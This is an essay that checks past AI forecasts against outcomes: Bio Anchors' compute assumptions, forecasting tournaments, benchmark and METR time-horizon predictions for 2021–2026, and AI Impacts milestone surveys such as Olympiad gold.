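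Some methods save little computation in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers who test it only on small models would miss most of the gain.

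This is a problem for Bio Anchors, which multiplies computation by algorithmic progress as though the two were independent. If some methods help only because companies built larger training runs, part of the apparent error on algorithms is an error about how computation and algorithms interact. Cotra's 1.3 is still too low, however, since threefold and sixfold are both far above it.

### Recent training runs were smaller than outsiders thought

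Outsiders made the opposite error about recent training runs and overestimated the computation they used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, published internal data showing that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

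One such outsider was Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he revised this guess, assuming half as many chips and a number format in which they run at half the speed. Together these changes imply about a quarter as much computation, so if the revision is right, his first guess was about two doublings too high. Nesov also pointed out that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

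Extending the trend for OpenAI's models would have given a larger error. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 100 times as much computation to train as the model before. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so another hundredfold step would have put GPT-5 at 2 × 10²⁷. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁵, which is one-fortieth of the trend's figure and less than GPT-4.5 took.

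The companies kept spending more on computing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. But a company's computing budget also covers experiments, smaller models and serving customers. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and training GPT-4.5 cost around 6% of that. Anyone who assumed that a fixed, large share of the budget went into one training run would have overestimated spending on that run.

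Analysts overestimated how much computation was used, so they may have missed some algorithmic progress. If a system reached a given ability with a quarter of the computation that analysts assumed, its developers' methods were four times as efficient as the analysts thought. However, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be representative of theirs.

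### The 2022 tournament's forecasts

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast similar quantities two years after Cotra, with more data and a shorter horizon. The 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered these questions forecast spending less accurately than she had. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, according to Hadshar. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million, so the forecast was probably already too low when they made it. If OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 before the end of 2024, as its release in February 2025 suggests, their median was about 3.5 doublings too low.

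The superforecasters' long-range forecast was further off. Their medians imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years and reach about $300 million in 2050. Spending on GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 passed that figure 25 years early.

The teams' written reasons help explain this. Hadshar records that one team thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of text to keep models small, or thought that technology companies were running out of easy money. In 2022 Cotra also came to think a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely, citing the fall in technology shares, and this turned out to be a good correction.

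The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and the top of their 90% range was 1.5 × 10¹⁸. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the best chips already provided about 4 × 10¹⁸. That figure assumes a chip running at full capacity, so it isn't comparable with the cost of a whole training run, but the tournament's question was also about chips. Five of the eight forecasters on one team had relied on outdated figures, mostly from a Wikipedia article, and predicted higher future prices than those already available.

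The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithms. Their forecasts implied that the computation needed to match AlexNet would halve every 1.6 years, compared with her 2 to 3.5 years. Epoch AI's estimate from historical data, published in December 2022, was 0.75 years. Cotra had slowed her rate because her goal was harder than image classification, but the superforecasters had no reason to do so because they were forecasting image classification alone. They still expected progress to slow from the rate Hernandez and Brown had found, and one team argued that gains as large as 44-fold rarely continue.

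With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of around 2090 instead of 2050. Her assumption that spending would grow faster accounts for more of this difference than any other input. The tournament's experts were closer to Cotra than the superforecasters were, typically by about a factor of ten, but most of them specialised in other risks, and only five or six AI experts answered these questions.

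### Did Cotra choose the date first?

Some critics doubt that the error on algorithms explains the late date. They suspect that Cotra, perhaps without realising it, was looking for a conclusion that would seem respectable in 2020, and that if she had put algorithmic progress at 200% a year, she would have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable. They point to her 2022 revision, which moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Cotra attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and only to a small extent to new events. The critics infer that she had some freedom to choose the original date.

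Alexander replies that she had little freedom over the input that mattered most, because there was only one suitable study, and that even its unadjusted rate would have given too late a date. The arithmetic supports the second point. At the study's unadjusted rate of 68% a year for algorithms and her own rate for computation, crossing twelve powers of ten takes about 18 years, compared with 22 at her chosen rate and 12 at the measured one.

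Cotra's spending forecast is better evidence against the critics. She predicted a $1 billion training run within five years, when the best-known one had cost less than $5 million. The forecast was too high. It also made transformative AI seem closer, so a forecaster looking for a late date would have had little reason to make it. The superforecasters had no stake in Cotra's conclusion, yet they expected much less spending than she did and a slower fall in the price of computation, halving every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5.

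The critics have a stronger case about how much computation a transformative system needs. Cotra chose the biological guesses and their weights, and moving the middle of the distribution by a few powers of ten changes the forecast date by years. The measured growth rates can't confirm or refute her choices, because they don't measure how much computation such a system needs.

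## Benchmark scores and task length, 2021 to 2026

Cotra underestimated the gains from better methods, and most people who forecast AI systems' test scores in 2021 and 2022 also guessed too low, in one case by almost 40 percentage points. A different group's forecasts for 2025 were close. Several forecasts for 2026 already look too low, but the size of the error is harder to judge because METR has changed the tasks behind its best-known measure.

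### The 2021 contest

When Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest opened in August 2021, the best score on MATH, a set of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. The forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, as Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper recalled on Planned Obsolescence in 2023.

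On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%. It rose to 68%, also far out in the tail of their forecasts. In log-odds, their forecasts were too low by 1.94 on MATH and 0.47 on MMLU. They did better on video recognition, where they forecast 73.0% and the result was somewhat higher but within their range. Systems did worse than forecast only on image classifiers' resistance to misleading pictures.

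The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, and the record until then was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

The same forecasters' prediction for June 2025 doesn't have this problem. They expected 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%, and Minerva nearly reached that score three years early. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. The contest's forecast was therefore at least 43 points too low, or 2.8 in log-odds.

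Other well-informed people expected even less progress than the forecasters did. Steinhardt, whose group had built MATH, was surprised that the forecast for 2025 was as high as 52%, and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. Somebody had told his group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do. He also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Minerva's score in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

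Hypermind's limit on the width of forecast ranges doesn't explain the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, gave a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have entered any distribution he liked. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that being able to do so would have put the result inside his 90% range.

The forecasters had little to extrapolate from, because only a couple of models had published scores on MATH. When Steinhardt's colleagues introduced the benchmark in January 2021, they reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. Other benchmarks might have been a better guide than MATH's short history. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced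 it.

Google built Minerva by training an existing language model further on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. Google had Minerva write out its working and took the most common answer from many attempts. MATH's creators were right that progress would require better methods, but almost nobody expected researchers to supply them within eighteen months.

### Forecasts for 2023 and 2024

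After the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour listing ways scores might rise, such as larger models, more mathematical training text and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each could add. The MATH score turned out to be 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was 86.4%, slightly above it. The Metaculus crowd forecasts were about as accurate.

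His reasoning was good, but he forgot that developers would train larger models on more data, and he assumed that only some of the improvements on his list would arrive, when nearly all of them did. Still, the exercise made him consider what researchers were likely to try next, which he couldn't have learned from the scores alone.

The Hypermind forecasters learned less from the first year. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. This seemed too low to Steinhardt, who estimated that combining two already published methods would score 74.2%. The forecasters had until mid-August to adjust, but the result still fell far outside their range. Their July figure was too low by 0.88 in log-odds, almost twice the previous year's miss on the same exam. The MATH result fell inside their range.

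Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast 2024 scores on benchmarks including QuALITY, a reading test with questions about long texts. Most again predicted scores that were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities they gave to the scores that AI systems later reached.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
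| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these are the chances of a score at least that high, the three outcomes were at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts, and the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts'. All six are above the median, but the experts' figures would not be alarming on their own. The three tests are also not independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised scores on all three. Both groups gave even lower odds to an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

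The superforecasters were at a disadvantage partly because they started from outdated information, as they did with the price of computation. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, they put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%. Minerva had just scored 50.3%, so they were in effect almost certain that the score would rise by less than five points in two years. They had probably not heard of Minerva. By the final stage, some participants were citing the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

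The experts' final forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt, forecasting at about the same time, had almost the same median (80.7%) but a 95th percentile of 97.5%. This difference matters more than its size suggests because the best score was 94.8% by the start of 2025, just below the experts' 95th percentile. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since most novices make their ranges too narrow.

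### The survey for 2025

The 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the best benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists the scores the organisers showed them, before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, along with the median forecasts and the outcomes.

| | Before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
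| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a system starts with, and 1 matches human experts. The close match between the forecasts and the outcome is less certain than it looks because the outcome covers only Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested two other leading models, which might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculated as the theoretical maximum, apparently without checking whether the benchmark had a maximum.

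In log-odds, the respondents' forecasts were 0.57 too low on OSWorld and 0.55 too high on SWE-bench Verified, but off by only 0.03 on FrontierMath. The respondents also underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark. Their forecasts for the other four results were not consistently too high or too low, which is a big change from 2021 and 2022.

The respondents had several reasons for expecting 88% on SWE-bench Verified. New "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed well suited to programming. Companies were competing on this benchmark, and Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model. Some respondents also argued that scores usually rise quickly to near the maximum once they start improving, so they forecast close to 90%. Some of those with lower forecasts seem to have started from 55% instead of o3's 71.7%, so the overshoot might have been larger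 if everyone had started from the newer figure.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Lifland co-wrote, overshot on the same benchmark. It predicted that the best score would be 85% by August 2025. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that month that the actual best score was about 75%.

Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling. It estimated that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, which wouldn't hold scores down to 81%, and the models it had tested could between them solve 87% of the problems. But a ceiling can slow the rise in scores well before they reach it. If the true maximum is 90%, a rise from 71.7% to 80.9% is a rise from about 80% to 90% of the solvable problems, a gain of 0.82 in log-odds, compared with 0.51 if the maximum is 100%. The respondents' forecasts would still have been too high, but systems would have improved more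 over the year than the raw scores imply.

The o3 announcement made the survey an easier test than it seems, because much of the improvement respondents had to forecast happened before the survey closed. On FrontierMath, o3's jump from 2% to 24% made up 78% of the total rise to 40.7%, measured in log-odds. On SWE-bench Verified, the jump made up nearly three fifths of the total. OSWorld had no o3 score for respondents to update on, and their forecasts for it were too low.

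Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 gave higher forecasts than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why early gains look slow

The percentage of problems that a system solves usually follows an S-shaped curve as its ability improves. Scores rise slowly at first because nearly all the problems are out of reach, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest are left. Suppose the log-odds of solving a problem go up by 1 every six months, starting from a score of 2%. The scores would be:

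2% → 5% → 13% → 29% → 53% → 75% → 89% → 96%

The score rises by only three points in the first six months. A forecaster who extends that in a straight line expects about 15% at the end of two years, but the actual score is 53%, even though underlying progress does not speed up. Straight-line forecasts made later err in the opposite direction. Someone who sees the score go from 53% to 75% and adds another 22 points expects 97% six months later, but the actual score is 89%.

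Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), thinks he made the first of these mistakes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The two steps are 0.71 and 0.81 in log-odds.

The S-curve can't account for everything, because progress in log-odds isn't steady either. The log-odds of the best MATH score rose by 2.6 in the contest's first year, almost entirely on the day Minerva was released, and by 0.8 in the second. A forecaster in 2021 who understood S-curves would still have had to anticipate Minerva's result to predict the first-year score.

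Forecasters also have to decide where the trend starts. FrontierMath scores rose from o3's 24% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later, an increase of 0.78 in log-odds. Another year at that rate would give 60% at the end of 2026. If the trend starts instead from the 2% that systems scored just before o3, the increase was 3.5, and another year at that rate would give 96%. The best score was already 94% in September 2026.

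### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

When Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, he forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Systems passed 32% a year early, and by September 2026 they had scored 94%, within three points of his 2030 forecast. His forecast for the end of 2026 was already too low by 3.5 in log-odds, a bigger miss than the 2021 contest's forecast for MATH.

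His other benchmark forecast was for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions. He expected a top score of 23% by the end of 2026, but systems had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecast was too low by at least 1.3 in log-odds, and the gap could grow because the top score could still rise during 2026.

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so a typical panellist was further off. But he calls his forecasts rushed, and both tests have answers a computer can check. Methods that improve AI's mathematics are also likely to improve its competitive programming, so the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

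They were also avoidable. Eight months before Todd's forecast, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. That was higher than the score Todd forecast for a year later.

### What a time horizon is

Percentages become less useful as systems approach 100%, so METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimate the time where nobody has done the task. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success:

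P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h divided by 4^(1/β). OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These are human working times, and the system itself may finish much faster.

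Some forecasts of time horizons in 2025 were too high. In a chart accompanying *AI 2027*, a line for accelerating progress reached an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours at the end of 2025. The best measured figure was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, at least 1.4 doublings lower.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that companies might have reached a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August if they had greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning and it had worked well. This was a possibility, not his median forecast. GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had become somewhat faster, without any very large jumps, and put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024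 and 210 over the longer record.

### Forecasts of time horizons for 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That figure was already above the public's median forecast and only about 9% below the experts'.

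The panel's numbers closely match the old, slow trend, in which the horizon doubled every 210 days. At that rate, the 1.5-hour horizon at the start of the survey would have reached 3.5 hours by the end of December. At Greenblatt's rate for 2025, it would have reached 5.6 hours. Todd gave 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

The experts' longer-range forecast was even more cautious, with a median year of 2030 for an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes slightly more than one doubling. Even at the old rate, that would have taken about nine months, but the experts allowed at least three years. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

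In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured at the time was about 5 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

By early March she considered this much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she pointed to Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after its predecessor and had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She didn't trust that number much, because its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more persuaded that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks METR thought would take people longer than 8 hours. On Planned Obsolescence, she now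 guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

METR's next major update came in November, after it had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

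Comparing the 27-hour figure with Cotra's forecasts isn't safe, because she was forecasting performance on tasks like the old ones. Taken at face value, 27 hours is very close to her original 24 and well inside her range, while her revised guess looks almost two doublings too high. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.5's 5 hours in November 2025 would have become about 50 hours a year later, so the new tasks are probably harder for their length than the old ones. Her January forecast may well have been too low for the original tasks, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

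The LEAP forecast has a similar problem. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons on the new tasks is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is now about 5 hours. The experts' median forecast would then be half a doubling too low, and Todd's forecast would be about right. This conversion between the two sets of tasks is rough.

### How much the horizons can be trusted

METR had already revised its task set once, in January 2026, when it re-estimated 14 models on a new version (METR, 2026). The results mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error. Those margins are wide, in large part because of uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The set has few very long tasks, so an error in the human time for one of them matters a lot.

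In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. It couldn't rule out zero change or changes twice as large. A 20% rise would have put Mythos's 80% horizon at 3.7 hours in May, above all three LEAP medians.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, larger than most of the forecast errors for 2026. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of how fast horizons will grow are easier to check than forecasts of how long they will be.

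The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), the statistician William Fithian refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth that forecasters extrapolated from was within the easier range of 2 to 30 minutes.

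Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to the measure on broader grounds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes of human work and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. His estimate is an extrapolation from an index of benchmark scores. Two months later, METR measured a horizon of about the same length at only 50% success, so some of the gap comes from his estimate and not from the difference between tests and real work.

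The rest of his objection is stronger, because models do worse in METR's own tests when no computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon forecast that was too low therefore shows only that the forecaster underestimated performance on well-specified software tasks.

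### Two trends and a new training method

Todd says his forecasts were low mainly because he had two trends to choose from. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would return to the old rate. His forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was a similar compromise, weighted towards the older trend.

A compromise like this is reasonable when the evidence is unclear, and it limits the error. Starting from 5 hours in late November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives about 48. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 29 hours, which is 0.7 doublings too low if the four-month trend continues and 0.7 too high if the seven-month trend holds instead. But everyone who hedges this way misses in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence of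 bias.

Reinforcement learning probably caused much of the change. Companies can automatically reward a model when its program runs or its answer is correct, which works well for programming and mathematics. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It linked the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computation for it. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, so growth had not slowed by then.

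OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster in 2026. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Forecasters in 2025 could not have seen this acceleration in the trend.

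The break in OpenAI's figures can explain only some of the misses for 2026, because systems had already passed Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, before the break. The later rise on FrontierMath, from about 40% to 94% in nine months, fits the timing of the break better. However, OpenAI's data cover one company and one kind of text, and other companies' models may have improved for other reasons.

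### Did the bias shrink and then return?

Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress rather than too little. The evidence was inconclusive, and the questions covered many topics besides benchmarks. An earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020 showed no bias across 34 questions, too few to examine benchmarks separately. An average over mixed questions can also hide benchmark forecasts that were too low, as it did in the tournament that Prieto analysed.

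For benchmarks, the bias toward low forecasts shrank after 2022 among people who followed the field closely. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were about right for 2023, and the AI Digest respondents were about right on average for 2025. But the AI Digest respondents expected much faster progress than most experts, and they had already seen some of that progress in o3's results. A more typical group might well have forecast too low again for 2025.

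The same doubt applies to the return of the bias in 2026. LEAP's panel is broader than the AI Digest's readership, and its members would probably have given lower forecasts in any year. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show whether the bias returned because the world changed or because different people answered.

Cotra forecast in both years, so her record is a better test. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high. In January 2026 she expected about 80% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by the end of the year. If the 94% that Todd reports for September is for the same tiers, her forecast was too low by 1.4 in log-odds with more than three months of the year left. Her January median for time horizons is close to METR's latest figure. One forecaster's change from slightly high to clearly low on mathematics is modest evidence that progress exceeded expectations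 again in 2026. The evidence is strongest for problems whose answers a computer can check.

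## Mathematical prizes and other dated milestones

Since 2016, AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have predicted the year in which an AI system will first do things such as fold laundry or solve a famous mathematical problem. Their dates were too early for several games and everyday tasks, and decades too late for mathematics.

### The 2016 survey and its grading

In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. Some had a clear test, such as beating the best human players of the strategy game StarCraft. Others needed a judge, such as giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

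In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened by 2023 and called them "just right" overall. By his count, the researchers set six dates too early and six too late. Only one miss, for the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. They named the correct year, 2023, for AI writing a good high-school history essay.

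This count favours milestones that came early, because in 2023 a milestone with a median date of 2026 could count as early but not yet as late. All six early milestones had a median of 2026. A fairer sample is the eleven milestones that were due by 2023, whether or not they were met.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Year reached, as Alexander graded it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
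| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | not yet |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | not yet |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2021 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | not yet |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2021 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021.5 | not yet |
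| Provide phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | not yet |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | not yet |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |

None of the eleven milestones with the nearest forecast dates came early. Five came in the forecast year or within a year of it, and six had still not been reached, so the researchers expected progress too soon on this group. Their forecasts were probably too late for the fifteen milestones they put at 2026. If those dates were good medians, AI systems should reach about half of the fifteen by the end of 2026, but they had already reached six by 2023.

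The count also depends on disputed rulings. Alexander marks transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved in his table for 2016, but as not achieved in his table for the 2022 survey. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft players in 2019, but it got its data from the game's software, and the milestone requires playing from video of the screen. Many people would also say that AI translation had reached the level of a fluent amateur by 2023. Four milestones count as early and nine as late under the strictest rulings, compared with seven early and four late under the most generous.

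Some milestones may look late only because no well-funded laboratory tried them. Under the rule, a milestone counts as met once a laboratory could achieve it, but a grader can usually see only what somebody has done. Companies have little reason to spend money on Angry Birds. Folding laundry is a better example of a late milestone, because a robot that did it well would sell.

The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was worded. For one image-classification milestone, respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 2020, while those asked for the probability by 2026 gave a median of 50%. The same group of experts therefore produced two median dates six years apart, so a forecast that was right to within a year was partly lucky. Nearly half of the 32 medians fell on 2026, ten years after the survey, which suggests that many respondents were choosing a round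 number of years.

### How the dates moved in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. A year later, Alexander judged that nine milestones had come earlier than the new median forecasts. None could have come late by then, because the earliest new median was 2024.

The nine milestones are also weaker evidence than they seem. AI systems had reached three of them before the survey opened, including the poker milestone, which the respondents expected in 2027. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached another five when it came out about three months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years, so they seriously underestimated progress, but a single product caused all five misses.

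Alexander's explanation is that researchers give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. In 2016 they predicted that the laundry milestone was five and a half years away, and in 2022 they predicted that it was five years away. Over those six years, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had simply repeated the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 group did well partly because progress happened to match the number of years researchers tend to give.

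The 2022 respondents were also poor at judging which tasks were easiest. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order. With a correlation this weak, tasks forecast earliest will tend to come later than expected, and tasks forecast latest will tend to come sooner. This effect does not depend on the kind of task, and it could explain some of the contrast between games and mathematics.

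Researchers had begun to forecast earlier dates for AI milestones in mathematics before most people noticed any progress there. In 2016 they expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of a top journal by 2066, and to match the best students in the Putnam competition, an American university contest, by 2051. In 2022 their median forecasts were 2037 and 2027. These forecasts shifted more than those for any other milestone.

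The 2023 survey followed ChatGPT's release. Its respondents gave earlier dates than the 2022 group for 21 of the 32 milestones and later dates for 11, but the average change was only one year. The dates for broader questions moved much more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. For machines that could do every occupation, the dates were 2136, 2164 and 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the 2023 dates for them differ by about 70 years, so they can't be precise forecasts of either.

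### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

Three years earlier, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had forecast when this would happen. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among domain experts, which was ten and five years too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

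Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had publicly compared their forecasts a few months before the tournament. They disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve and wanted a near-term event on which their views differed. Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better, but giving an event twice the probability that another forecaster does is only a modest advantage when it happens. The experts' lead over the superforecasters is larger, at nearly four to one, but it also comes from one event. The medal is also not independent of the misses on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

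### Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2024, mathematicians had solved one. Todd reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem such as one of these, and their median answer was about 2054.

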